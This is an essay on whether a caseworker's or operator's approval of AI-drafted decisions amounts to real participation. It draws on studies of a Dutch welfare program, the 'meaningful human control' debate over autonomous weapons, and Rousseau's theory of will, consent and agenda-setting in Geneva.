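# When human approval of an AI decision counts as taking part in it

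## What is the difference between approving a decision and making it?

Software now prepares many decisions that take effect only once a person approves them. It recommends who should get a welfare payment, which patients a hospital should call in first, or which object on a screen a soldier should treat as a target. The organisations that use such systems tend to say that a human makes the final decision, and in one sense that is usually true. It is harder to say whether that person has taken part in deciding. The answer matters to lawyers, engineers, psychologists and philosophers. In the eighteenth century, Jean-Jacques Rousseau asked a similar question about what makes a law a people's own when someone else has drafted it.

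At a benefits office, for example, a system might read each application for help with rent and living costs, check it against the office's records, apply the rules and draft an award with a monthly amount and a start date. The draft appears on a caseworker's screen next to a button marked "approve". The office pays nothing until she clicks the button.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch municipality that runs something close to this imaginary office. Its caseworkers use a program called Avola, which applies coded rules drawn from the written law on welfare benefits to work out whether an applicant qualifies. Avola's result is advice, and the caseworker makes the final decision. The municipality stresses to citizens in its public register of algorithms that the program decides nothing automatically.

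### Gates and switches

People often use the phrase "human in the loop" both for a person whose approval a system needs and for a person who could step in if she wanted to. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate the two by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If an automated decision cannot take effect without her approval, her role is *sign-off*. If it would take effect anyway and she can only stop or change it, her role is *override*.

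Suppose the caseworker falls ill for a week and nobody replaces her. In the office as described, drafts pile up and no applicant gets paid. Now suppose the office had changed one setting, so that the system pays each award after two days unless she stops it. Her screen and drafts are the same, but her absence now means that everybody gets paid, including the people whose awards the system got wrong. Engineers have sometimes treated this as a small difference. On a well-known scale of automation published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, a computer that acts if the human approves is at level 5, and a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto is at level 6. Baum and Laux think the scale presents a difference in kind as one more increment.

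A caseworker who can override the system, but watches every draft and stops none, makes no difference to any payment. Her watching still has some value on Baum and Laux's account, because she would have stopped a bad award if one had come along. If the office required her endorsement, she would be a gate, "however routine" the endorsement had become.

A person's role can also vary between decisions within the same system. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is a gate for the lane changes and a switch for the route. She has no say over the emergency stop as it happens, though she may have been able to adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand. The benefits office could likewise require sign-off on new awards but allow only an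 override on the yearly adjustment of old ones. Saying that a system has a human in the loop is therefore incomplete without specifying which decision the human is involved in.

Even when completed, the phrase "in the loop" describes a person's position in a causal chain and leaves open whether that person judges anything. Baum and Laux say explicitly that someone who has to click "approve" for every decision, and does so without any genuine judgment, is in the loop by their definition. They call the gate role "constitutive", meaning only that no decision is issued without the person in that role. The word may mislead readers interested in participation, because it sounds as though the person helps to shape the decision.

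In the extreme case, a caseworker approves every award the AI drafts. No award is paid without her approval, but she has no influence on which awards are made, because the office would pay exactly the same ones if it abolished her post and paid the drafts directly.

The caseworker who always approves the AI's decisions does make them in one sense, because her approval gives them their force. Similarly, a minister who signs forty orders makes them law, and if one turns out badly, she can't excuse herself by saying she never read it. But her officials made the orders in another sense, by settling what they say, and the caseworker has no share in that kind of making. When an office says that a human makes the final decision, it may be claiming only that a human issues it, while the applicant understands that a human considered her case.

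The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, for staff to review. The model does not draft awards. A spokesperson said decisions on the selected cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff", according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. That promise covers who will decide, but not how closely they will study each case. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to similar reassurances when they rest on the words "human in the loop". They compare this to greenwashing because the phrase suggests safety and spares the speaker from explaining what the human is there to do and what their presence achieves.

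### Two caseworkers

Suppose two people, Ruth and Martin, work in the benefits office with the same training, screen and button. When a draft award comes up, Ruth checks whether it meets the applicant's need by looking at the rent, the number of children and the letter attached to the file. Martin focuses on clearing the queue, because he has sixty drafts to get through by five o'clock and each approval leaves one fewer.

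On most days nobody could tell Ruth and Martin apart. The system is usually right, so Ruth usually approves, and in the log both caseworkers click the same button at much the same rate, though Ruth is perhaps a little slower. They also occupy the same causal position. Baum and Laux allow that two people in identical causal roles may form their judgments differently, although the contrast they draw is narrower than the one between Ruth and Martin. They compare a judge who weighs a computed risk score alongside her own legal reasoning with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through a digital overlay. The judge, unlike the surgeon, could in principle have reached the same view by other means. Ruth might fall anywhere between the two, depending on whether she reads the original documents or the system's summary of them. Martin forms no judgment about the award, so the comparison does not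 apply to him.

Martin carries out what we can provisionally call a *procedure without its own aim*, meaning a set of steps that counts as done well once someone has completed it, whatever they decided and why. The steps can still be useful. Martin's click leaves a record with a name on it and slows the system down to a human pace. Such a procedure isn't necessarily flawed, either. A fair lottery for school places counts as well run whichever children win. But a benefits award can be wrong, because there is a fact, or at least a reasonable dispute, about what the applicant needs and what the law entitles her to, so Martin can complete his part perfectly while an applicant is left without money for her rent.

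Suppose the claimant's rent went up in March but the office's records still show the old figure, so the system drafts an award that is too low. Ruth notices the new tenancy agreement in the file and rejects the draft, whereas Martin approves it. De Troya and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case for Avola. A check against out-of-date records produces a wrong recommendation, and a caseworker who trusts the program as a plain statement of the law approves it. The safeguard fails even though the caseworker has completed every required step.

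The difference between Ruth and Martin may come from their working conditions as well as their character. Martin may care about applicants as much as Ruth does. But if his manager counts cleared files, and he must explain every rejection in writing but no approvals, then his office has set him the task of clearing the queue. One participant in the Dutch study, a legal adviser at a civil society organisation, pointed out that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. Perhaps they are short of time, and perhaps they hesitate to disagree with Avola because they must then justify doing so to quality-assurance staff. This is conjecture, since none of the study's eight participants was a caseworker and the study did not set out to measure how often caseworkers depart from the program's advice. De Troya and colleagues did find that the municipality kept no error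 figures for Avola. In its own assessment of the program's effect on fundamental rights, the municipality answered that errors happen but are too marginal to quantify. Without such figures, an office would struggle to find out whether its caseworkers decide as Ruth does or as Martin does.

There is a way to find out, at least in part. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) is about a different workplace, companies whose AI agents increasingly carry out the companies' own research. It asks those companies to disclose both which consequential decisions they reserve for human authorisation and how they make sure that the people who authorise can form their own judgment, for instance by planting flawed proposals and measuring what share the reviewers override. In the benefits office, this would mean slipping some drafts with the wrong rent into the queue. Ruth would reject most of them and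 Martin would approve them, so the office could tell their reviews apart.

The test has a limit. A third caseworker might hunt for planted errors because the office scores her on finding them, and never ask whether an award meets anyone's need. Her sign-off would have an aim, since she could do it badly, but the aim would only be to copy figures accurately. Her position would be better than Martin's but still somewhat short of Ruth's.

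### The fire button

Campaigners against autonomous weapons faced the same problem more than a decade ago, and the phrase many people now use for its solution comes from them. In March 2013 the British government told parliament that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. The campaign group Article 36 thought this too vague, because a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had held that an unmanned aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensors could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, therefore called for *meaningful human control* over each attack. Under this proposal, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system picked this object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the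 information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group added that somebody always sets the parameters of a weapon's mission beforehand, so doing that is clearly not enough by itself.

Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, used similar language that year when he told the Human Rights Council that human beings should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK reported in *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), which the campaigners gave to diplomats in Geneva that November, describes a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop, but the group said this kind of control is not meaningful. Martin has more information available, since the file is one click away,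 but he doesn't use it.

The word "meaningful" was important to the phrase "meaningful human control" but was left undefined. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the NGO Article 36 with coining the term and notes that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear what humans were supposed to control. Some took the phrase to require a human decision on every target, while others thought that careful design of a reliable system could be enough. The vagueness seems to have helped the phrase gain support. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, write that many states welcomed it partly because it left room for some autonomous functions and spared everyone from having to define autonomy.

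Article 36 had set civilian technology aside in an endnote, but others soon included it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the idea a philosophical basis meant to cover self-driving cars as well as weapons, with two conditions they called tracking and tracing. They also denied that being in the loop is sufficient for control, and added that even a substantial causal contribution may not be enough, for instance when the person cannot understand what the system can do. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, applies the concept to automated driving and surgical robots. Abbink and colleagues add software that supports decisions such as hiring, which is similar to the caseworker's situation.

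The phrase "meaningful human control" kept its original purpose as its use spread. In Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), the point of such control is to avoid responsibility gaps, cases in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. Taking part in a decision may be different from being responsible for it. The benefits office could write into Martin's contract that he answers for every award bearing his name. It could then blame him for the wrong rent figure, but he would have had no more part in setting the award than before.

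Current writing on weapons still has to address the objection that human involvement is sufficient if a person makes the final decision on each target. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) considers this objection and holds that a human has been displaced once her judgment no longer affects the outcome. It concedes that humans need not make the decisions at every step. That concession seems right for the benefits office too. Ruth doesn't need to do the arithmetic, and some decisions may properly be made before any file reaches her, when people give the system standing instructions that set the aims and limits for many later awards.

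Even if an award requires the caseworker's approval, she may not have formed a view of the case. If she has, the options she is given may not let her act on it, and her manager may care more about clearing the queue than hearing it. What must be true of her, the choice she is offered and the institution she works in for her approval to count as taking part in the decision?

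## What makes a decision an act of one's own will, according to Rousseau?

In *The Social Contract*, his 1762 book on what makes political authority legitimate, Rousseau asked how people can live under laws and still obey only themselves. His answer, roughly, is that they can if the laws come from their own will. He therefore had to explain what counts as a people's own will, how someone else's will can take its place, and what a vote or silence shows about it. He wrote about citizens in assembly and did not discuss officials who approve drafts that someone else has prepared, so any application of his text to the benefits office is an inference, and some of these inferences are weaker than others.

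### A will and a pair of legs

In Book III, chapter 1, Rousseau writes that every free action has two causes, the will that determines the act and the power that carries it out. To walk to a tree, a man must will to go there, and his feet must take him. If a paralysed man wills to run and an able-bodied man wills not to, both stay where they are. Rousseau thinks the same is true of states, where the legislature supplies the will, the executive supplies the force, and nothing should happen unless the two concur.

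Suppose Ruth, who checks each draft against the applicant's needs, rejects an award because the rent is wrong, but the system pays it anyway because nobody connected the reject button to the payments. Like Rousseau's paralysed man, she has the will but lacks the power. Martin, who approves drafts to clear his queue by five o'clock, is a harder case. His click has power, since no award goes out without it, and he has a will, since he wants the queue gone. By Rousseau's test, his clicking is a free action. But he has not willed the award, because he would have clicked just the same if the draft had said four hundred pounds instead of six hundred.

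The first condition for willing approval that we can infer from this chapter is that the approver has an aim that the award itself can meet or fail to meet. Ruth wants the family to be able to pay its rent, and a wrong figure defeats that aim. Martin also has an aim of his own, but no figure could defeat it, so his approval is a procedure without its own aim.

Rousseau gives no example of legs carrying a man somewhere he has not chosen to go, but he does say in Book II, chapter 1, that power can pass from one person to another and will cannot. This seems to imply that when Martin approves awards, he gives the office his power to act but not his will. The people who wrote the eligibility rules and set up the system supplied the will, if anybody did.

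### Willing what someone else wills

That chapter is about sovereignty, the people's authority to make law. Rousseau holds that a people cannot give this authority away, because it is the exercise of their own will. A people may declare that it now wills what a certain man wills, or at least what he says he wills, but it cannot promise to will whatever he wills tomorrow. Rousseau argues that it is absurd for a will to bind itself for the future, and that no will has to consent to something that is not for the good of the one who wills. He concludes that a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people.

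Rousseau allows that a proposal can become the will of those who take it up, even if someone else thought of it. If this also holds for individuals, Ruth can will an award that software drafted, as long as she takes it up at the time, with that award in front of her. Suppose Martin instead decides in January, after some weeks of good drafts, to approve whatever the system produces. He may have thought hard about that decision, but he has never considered the award he approves in June, so he cannot have willed it in January. Approving an award by one's own will therefore seems to require an act of will at the time of approval.

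Old laws can meet that condition without a new vote. In Book III, chapter 11, Rousseau writes that yesterday's law does not bind today, but that the sovereign people continually confirm the laws they could repeal and don't. These laws differ from Martin's resolution because people can examine and reject what a law contains, whereas a promise to approve whatever arrives has no content until the drafts come in. Rousseau doesn't draw this distinction explicitly, but it seems the best way to make the two chapters consistent. It also leaves open how far people can will many later decisions by setting the rules for them in advance.

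Rousseau applies his principle to parliaments in Book III, chapter 15 of *The Social Contract*. He argues that deputies cannot represent the people's will, because a will is either the same will or a different one, with nothing in between. He says the English are free only while they are electing members of parliament.

Scholars disagree about the reason for this. In *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, Hatch (2024) disputes the political philosopher Joshua Cohen's view that direct participation in lawmaking is a safeguard that keeps the people's sovereignty stable. Hatch replies that if Cohen were right, Rousseau should have written that the people cannot rely on deputies to represent them, but he wrote that deputies cannot be representatives at all. In Book II, chapter 1, Rousseau also says first that will cannot be transferred, and only then adds that another person's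 will cannot be counted on to keep agreeing with the people's. On Hatch's reading, my agent's will is not mine even when he wants exactly what I want, because his capacity to decide is not the same capacity as mine.

The disagreement matters to the benefits office. If the trouble with deputies is that they drift, a reliable enough system would remove it. Once the drafts had for years matched what Ruth would have decided, nothing would be lost if she stopped looking at them. Drift is also less of a worry with software than with deputies. Rousseau thought a private will could stay in agreement with the people's only by chance, but an office can test a program and correct it until the agreement is no accident. On Hatch's reading, testing doesn't meet the objection, because Ruth would still not have decided anything even though the office paid applicants the right amounts.

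Hatch's reading fits the wording better, but it doesn't follow that an office should prefer Ruth's own decisions to accurate ones. Rousseau's argument is about whose decision it is, and an applicant who is behind with the rent may reasonably care more about whether the figure is accurate.

### Silence and fear

Rousseau allows people to consent without doing anything, provided they are free to object. In Book II, chapter 1, he says that a ruler's commands can pass for the people's will so long as the people, "being free to oppose them", offer no opposition. In Book III, chapter 18, he describes how a government can abuse this by forbidding assemblies on the pretext of keeping the peace, then citing as proof of support a silence it "does not allow to be broken". His example is the decemvirs, Roman magistrates who tried to stay in office by forbidding the people to meet. His remedy is to hold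 assemblies on fixed dates, with no summons needed, and to open each with the same two separate votes, one on whether to keep the present form of government and one on whether to leave it in the hands of those now running it.

This doctrine applies most directly to override. In the version of the office where each award goes out after two days unless the caseworker stops it, her silence could count as consent only if she could have stopped the award. It does not count as consent in the week she is ill, or when her queue is so long that the two days run out before she can open the file.

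Like silence, an explicit sign-off can fail to show what a person thinks. In Book IV, chapter 2, Rousseau describes citizens who have lost their liberty and still vote, but fear and flattery turn their votes into acclamation. He repeats a story from Tacitus about the Roman senate under the emperor Otho. The senators cursed Otho's rival Vitellius while making a deafening noise, so that if Vitellius ever came to power, he would not know what each of them had said. A log that shows four hundred approvals and no rejections could likewise come from an office where everybody agrees with the drafts or from one where nobody dares to disagree.

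If Martin must justify every rejection in writing but no approvals, he may not be free to refuse. Rousseau's examples of compulsion are more severe. In Book I, chapter 3, a brigand with a pistol stops a traveller, who gives up his purse out of necessity or, at most, prudence. In a note on voting, Rousseau says that living in a country shows consent to its authority only if the state is free, because elsewhere a man's family, his property, violence or the lack of anywhere to go may keep him there. Having to fill in a form is much milder than any of these. Rousseau shows what kind of pressure undermines consent, but not how much pressure it takes. It seems safe to infer that the office cannot cite Martin's approvals as evidence that he agrees while it makes disagreeing harder. Rousseau's text doesn't settle whether Martin is free enough to will an award.

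### What a voter is asked

The conditions so far apply to any will, but Rousseau's best-known idea is the *general will*, which citizens have together as members of one body and which is directed at their common good. Each citizen also has a *particular will*, directed at his own interest, which may conflict with the general will. Groups such as guilds have wills too, and a guild's will is general in relation to its members but particular in relation to the state. In Book II, chapter 3, Rousseau distinguishes the general will from the *will of all*, which is only the sum of the particular wills.

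Suppose a hundred villagers vote on which lanes to repair, and each wants his own lane repaired first. The vote will show which lane has the most houses. If each villager instead asks which rule for repairing lanes would be best for the village, himself included, the vote will collect a hundred opinions on a single question. In Book II, chapter 4, Rousseau explains why people who care about themselves might answer that question fairly. When a rule applies to everybody, each man takes the word "each" to mean himself, so he thinks of himself when he votes for all.

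Rousseau also says that if we take away the pluses and minuses in the particular wills that cancel one another, the general will remains as the sum of the differences. The passage is obscure, but the plainest reading is that conflicting private interests cancel out, leaving what people have in common. He thinks this works only if citizens have adequate information and judge separately. If sixty of the hundred villagers vote as their guild tells them, he would count the guild as a single vote, and because it outweighs everybody else, the result is just the guild's particular will.

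For Rousseau, then, voters making a shared decision are judging a question rather than stating preferences. In Book IV, chapter 2, he says that the assembly asks citizens whether a proposed law conforms to the general will, not exactly whether they approve of it. Each citizen's vote states his opinion about the general will. Similarly, a juror who votes to acquit reports her view of the evidence, not a wish about the defendant. The comparison is not Rousseau's, and he held that the general will cannot judge individuals. He says that a citizen who loses a vote on the general will was mistaken, whereas someone who loses a vote about preferences has only failed to get what he wanted.

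A voter can also answer a different question from the one the assembly asked. In Book IV, chapter 1, Rousseau says that a man who sells his vote has not extinguished the general will in himself, since apart from the bribe he wants the public good as much as anyone. His fault is "changing the state of the question", because he answers that the law would benefit some man or party when the assembly asked whether it would benefit the state. Rousseau concludes that the rules of an assembly should above all ensure that citizens are always asked the right question and always answer it.

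This passage fits Martin's case more closely than any other in the book. The office asks him whether this is the right award for this applicant. He instead answers the question of whether approving it would shorten the queue, and the answer to that is always yes. Like the man who sells his vote, he may still care about what he is neglecting. We can also infer that the office shares the fault if its screen shows him how many files remain but makes him go through two menus to reach the applicant's letter.

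Information differs from the other conditions because bad information misdirects the will without removing it. Rousseau says that we always will our own good but do not always see what it is, and that a people is often deceived but never corrupted. If the new tenancy agreement never reached the file, Ruth will approve an award that is too low, but she will still have decided it, though wrongly. The exception is when she knows almost nothing about the case, like the operator who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, because then she has nothing in particular to will.

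In *Rousseau's Ambivalent Perspective on Popular Sovereignty*, Nikolakakis (2023) finds only one intended source of information for citizens in Rousseau's text, a public magistracy modelled on the Roman censor. He doubts whether opinions formed in that way would be the citizens' own. A caseworker who reads an AI system's summary of a file has a similar difficulty, because the system that drafted the award also selected the evidence she uses to judge it.

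### Laws and single cases

The comparison between citizens and caseworkers has an important limit. In Book II, chapters 4 and 6, Rousseau argues that the general will can only make laws, and that a law must come from all the citizens and apply to all of them. A law may create classes of people and set the qualifications for each, but it may not name anyone as a member. A people acts as sovereign when it passes a law that gives help with rent to households below a certain income. If it votes to give six hundred pounds to one particular household, it acts as a magistrate, Rousseau's word for someone who holds government office, and issues a decree. Rousseau says the Athenians acted as magistrates when they voted honours to one man and penalties to another. Ruth's awards are also decrees in this sense, so they do not express the general will, however well she judges them.

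His reason is that a single case has the public on one side and an individual on the other, with no common interest. A citizen who votes on a general rule has to live under it himself, which gives him a reason to be fair. Ruth does not have to live on the awards she approves, so if she cares whether a stranger can pay the rent, it must be for some other reason.

Rousseau's ban on representation does not apply to her work either. In Book III, chapter 15, he says that others cannot represent the people in making laws, but can and should represent them in carrying laws out. Spector (2024), in *Rousseau's Case against Democracy*, explains that Rousseau's sovereign people approve or refuse laws and choose and dismiss the officials who govern, but that it does not follow that they should deliberate about particular matters of government. Rousseau therefore does not support the claim that the people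 must decide each case themselves, and this part of his theory gives no reason why they could not entrust the calculation of awards to a machine.

Some of the conditions still apply more clearly than others despite this limit. Rousseau's remark about will and power concerns every free action, and he first illustrates it with a man walking, then turns to the state. His claim that a will cannot bind itself for the future is also about wills in general. So three conditions apply fairly easily to a caseworker: an aim that the award can satisfy, a present act, and freedom to refuse. The condition about the right question applies less clearly, because it comes from what an assembly asks its citizens, and nobody asks Ruth about the general will.

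Rousseau does, however, discuss officials directly in Book III, chapter 2, where he finds three wills in a magistrate: his private will, which seeks his own advantage; the corporate will he shares with his colleagues, which serves the government; and the will of the people. The will of the people ought to guide the other two, but by nature the order is the reverse, and each member of a government "is first of all himself, then a magistrate, and then a citizen". Martin's wish to be home by five is an example of private will. Corporate will would include an office's wish to report short queues.

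In the previous chapter, Rousseau says that the dominant will of a government should be nothing but the general will or the law. So he would presumably have a caseworker ask what the law gives this applicant. For Ruth to have an aim of her own, then, she must hold the aim of the law herself. A private aim doesn't count, and it isn't enough that somebody else in her building holds the aim of the law.

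### "Forced to be free"

Critics have long objected that nobody can say what the general will is, and that anyone who claims to know it can use that claim against those who disagree.

The first objection starts from two readings of Rousseau. According to *Rousseau's Legacy in Two Conceptions of the General Will* (2012), the general will is sometimes whatever the people decide when they legislate together, and sometimes a fact about the society that their decisions may miss. The first reading makes it hard to see why Rousseau says the general will is always right, while the second makes it hard to see why anyone needs to vote.

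Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, hold that the will of a group is indeterminate. They give an example from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual rankings. Seven voters rank three candidates. Four rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* third. Two have the order *b*, *c*, *a*, and one has *c*, *b*, *a*. If we count first choices, *a* wins with four votes. If we give two points for a first place and one for a second, *b* wins by nine points to eight. The voters' preferences are the same in both counts, so they don't settle which candidate the group wanted. Revel and Pénigaud add that people's stated preferences depend on the options they see, and that modern societies contain conflicts of interest that reasoning will not resolve.

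Hatch answers the puzzle about the two readings by defining a will as a capacity for choosing one's actions in the light of some idea of what is good. A will therefore needs both that idea and a way of working out how to act on it. Citizens share such a capacity the way Supreme Court justices share the power to decide cases, which none of them can exercise alone. If Hatch is right, the general will doesn't have to have a fixed content before the vote. Similarly, someone who wants a restful holiday but hasn't chosen between the coast and the mountains already has a will, and she makes it definite by deciding.

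The case of the seven voters then seems less troubling, because each way of counting votes is a different way of deciding, and a group can agree on which to use. Rousseau says in Book I, chapter 5, that majority voting rests on a convention that everyone must have accepted at least once. But real peoples have rarely, if ever, agreed unanimously on a voting rule. And if citizens share no conception of the common good, Hatch's account seems to imply that they have no general will to exercise, so the reply doesn't answer Revel and Pénigaud's point about lasting conflict.

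The second objection starts from Book I, chapter 7, where Rousseau says that the whole body of citizens will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, which means only that he "will be forced to be free". In Book IV he adds that the outvoted were mistaken about their own will, and he praises Genoa for displaying the word "Liberty" on its prisons and on the chains of its galley slaves. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (2022) notes that for much of the twentieth century scholars stressed his supposed totalitarianism. One of them, Jacob Talmon, thought the general will resembled a mathematical truth. A leader who believed he had found such a truth would have little need to hold a vote. Revel and Pénigaud warn that anyone who could claim to perfectly embody what the people want could silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share.

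The best defence of Rousseau's phrase "forced to be free" comes from its context. The man whom Rousseau would compel wants the rights of a citizen without the duties, and compelling him is part of an arrangement that secures each citizen "against all personal dependence". According to Loveless, in *Forced to be Free*, Rousseau was trying to solve the problem that cooperation needs a governing will, while freedom seems to require that each person be subject only to his own will. A law that binds everyone alike partly meets both demands, because it leaves no one at the mercy of another person's whims.

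The reply also has to explain who may declare the general will. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* argues that Rousseau changed his mind about this. In his *Discourse on Political Economy* of 1755, rulers could follow the general will simply by being just, and seldom needed to call an assembly. In *The Social Contract*, the citizens must declare it themselves, each using his own judgment of the common good. Rousseau adds that if the majority no longer has the qualities of the general will, nobody is free, whichever side he takes. A leader who dispenses with the vote could therefore cite the *Discourse* in support, but not *The Social Contract*.

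I find this reply convincing against the charge that Rousseau hands the general will to a leader, but less convincing when applied to someone who votes against a law and then has to obey it. That person can be said to will the law only if taking part in the vote under a rule he accepted is enough, and Rousseau gives no test for telling when a majority still has the qualities of the general will. Spector still counts the indeterminacy of the general will and the phrase about forcing people to be free among the difficulties that later democratic theorists are trying to overcome.

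A benefits office could make a similar claim about its caseworkers. Suppose Ruth rejects the draft with the old rent figure, a quality-assurance team reverses her decision, and the log records the award as "approved by caseworker". Her manager tells her that she really wants the office to apply the rules correctly, that the rules produced this figure, and that she has therefore approved it in every way that matters. He is using Rousseau's argument about the outvoted citizen, but its conditions aren't met. That citizen had a vote that the assembly counted, and the law he opposed also binds the people who outvoted him. None of this is true of Ruth. The office may well have the authority to overrule her, but the award is then the office's decision, and the log should name whoever made it.

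## Does a person who can only accept or reject proposals share in the decision?

Ruth can reject the draft with the old rent figure, but the office has given her no way to write in the right one. She can only accept or reject proposals that others have drafted, a power political scientists call *gatekeeping*. She lacks the power of *agenda-setting*, which means deciding which proposals go to the people who vote or approve, and how they are worded. Rousseau knew this division of labour from Geneva, where he was born, and the things he wrote about it over some ten years are hard to reconcile with one another.

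### Geneva

In eighteenth-century Geneva, a new law needed the approval of the General Council, an assembly open to every adult man with citizen rights. There were about 1,500 such men in a city of 18,500 people, by a count that *Reforming Democracy* (2018) quotes. The Small Council, a body of about twenty-five magistrates, ran the city from day to day. Under a settlement of 1738, no proposal could reach the General Council unless the Small Council and a larger Council of Two Hundred had approved it first. The citizens could therefore reject a law, but the magistrates could block it before it came to a vote of the citizens.

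In the 1755 dedication of his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* to the republic of Geneva, Rousseau praised this arrangement. He wanted all citizens to share the right of making laws, but only the magistrates to propose them. The magistrates should propose new laws rarely, and the people should be just as slow to consent. He thought that rash and self-interested projects had ruined Athens, and that people respect laws mainly because they are old. This is an argument for stability, since laws change very little when both the magistrates and the people are cautious. It applies poorly to a benefits office, where caution on both sides leaves an applicant without money for rent.

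*The Social Contract* (Book II, chapter 7) describes the Legislator, a founder such as Lycurgus of Sparta, who works out a whole system of laws for a people that could not have designed one. The Legislator may not enact any of it, because the right to make law stays with the people. Rousseau argues that nobody can be sure one man's will agrees with the general will until the people have voted freely. He notes that even the decemvirs, who drew up Rome's early laws, told the Romans that no proposal would pass without their consent and urged them to be authors of their own laws. On this view, people can be authors of a text that someone else wrote, which is about the best support Rousseau offers for treating sign-off as a share in the decision.

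Two details of the chapter weaken that support. First, the Legislator has nothing to gain from his draft, since he holds no office under the laws he writes, and Lycurgus gave up his throne before he began. But an office that commissions software to draft awards also has to pay them. Second, the Legislator attributes his laws to the gods, because he may not use force and, Rousseau thinks, an unformed people cannot follow his reasons. The people still vote, but voters who believe that a god wrote the draft are unlikely to look for mistakes in it. There is a similar difficulty with the caseworker in de Troya and colleagues' hypothetical case, who takes the program's result as a plain statement of the law, though they do not make this comparison.

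By 1764 Rousseau had reason to see Geneva less kindly. Two years earlier the Small Council had condemned *The Social Contract* and ordered his arrest. Citizens protested through "representations", formal complaints they had a legal right to bring to the magistrates, but the Small Council rejected these without putting them to the General Council. In the seventh of his *Letters Written from the Mountain*, written in response, Rousseau tells the Genevans that nothing is freer than their lawful condition and nothing more servile than their actual one. They vote their own laws and taxes, elect their leaders and decide on war and peace, and the magistrates address them as sovereign lords. But the body that carries out the laws also interprets them, and if it breaks them, the citizens cannot put that right. The sovereign cannot "speak except when they [the magistrates] interrogate" it.

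Although that seems to reject the Dedication, Rousseau calls the government's exclusive right to propose laws "very reasonable" in the ninth letter. He argues that a democracy could hardly survive if every member could start the legislative process at any time.

The eighth letter partly resolves this. In it, Rousseau separates complaints that ask for a new law from complaints that the magistrates have broken an existing one. He lets the magistrates block a request for a new law, because the old law stays in force and nobody loses a right. If they could also block complaints about their own conduct, they would be judges in their own cause, so those complaints must be able to reach the General Council. On this reading, Rousseau objects in 1764 less to magistrates drafting the laws than to their power to stop anyone from asking whether they have kept to what the citizens already decided.

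The distinction is useful in the benefits office. A caseworker who thinks the rules on rent are not generous enough is asking for a new law, and the office may reasonably tell her that she has no authority to change it. When Ruth points out that the system used last year's rent, she is saying that the draft breaks the office's existing rules. Rousseau's reasoning suggests that she needs a way to have that complaint decided by someone who did not produce the draft.

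### Gatekeepers or framers

Near the end of Book IV, chapter 1, of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau says that nothing can take the right to vote from citizens. He then lists the rights to give an opinion, to propose, to divide a question into parts and to discuss it, which he says governments always take great care to keep for their own members. He adds that the subject would need a separate treatise. He never wrote one, so scholars have had to work out what he would have written.

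Putterman (2003), in *Rousseau on Agenda-Setting and Majority Rule*, disputed the view that a people who vote only on what experts have prepared can do little more than applaud. He argued that Rousseau gives representatives the power to initiate laws, yet citizens remain sovereign and politically active. In a reply, *Rousseau's Anti–Agenda-Setting Agenda and Contemporary Democratic Theory*, Scott (2005) denied that Rousseau's sovereign people ever delegate this power. He said Putterman mistook for a solution what was, in Rousseau's view, the chief danger to a people that makes its own laws. Rousseau expected a government's corporate will to press constantly against the sovereign. If officials with this tendency alone could put questions to the assembly, they would never have to defy it, because they could leave out the awkward ones.

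Putterman partly conceded the point in a reply in the same volume of the journal, whose title called the people "gatekeepers, not framers". He had argued that the sovereign was barred from drafting laws. He now held that the people have a right to take part when others set the agenda, so citizens may discuss, propose and oppose laws, although they need not write them. He thought it mattered more that the majority is free to check those who do.

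After this concession, Scott and Putterman are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Scott can cite the seventh letter, and according to *Reforming Democracy* he admits that the passage in the ninth letter is the strongest evidence against him. On new laws, the Dedication and the ninth letter support Putterman's reading, and it takes some effort to read them otherwise. But the seventh letter shows what happens to a right of refusal when the people who hold it can do nothing else, and Rousseau's fears there are the ones Scott describes.

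*Reforming Democracy* interprets the *Letters* as showing that Rousseau expected ordinary citizens to take an active and routine part in legislation and government. Joshua Cohen defends the magistrates' monopoly on proposing laws on the grounds that somebody should review proposals before the assembly sees them, and that the people can dismiss a government that refuses to propose the laws they want. The article accepts both points but argues that they do not answer those who see the monopoly as a limit on popular sovereignty. Dismissing a government is also an impractical way for the people to change a single clause of a proposed law.

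Urbinati (2012), in *Rousseau on the Risks of Representing the Sovereign*, thinks that Rousseau never wanted much participation. In her account, he separates will from judgement. Magistrates and delegates deliberate, and the people then give or withhold a "direct (but silent) ratification". She criticises this by comparing his assembly to the Roman senate under the emperors, which kept its right to make laws, but whose approval became an empty formality because in practice only the emperor proposed them. She seems to separate will from judgement too sharply, though, because a vote in Rousseau's assembly is itself a judgement about the general will, even if silence may limit what else citizens can contribute.

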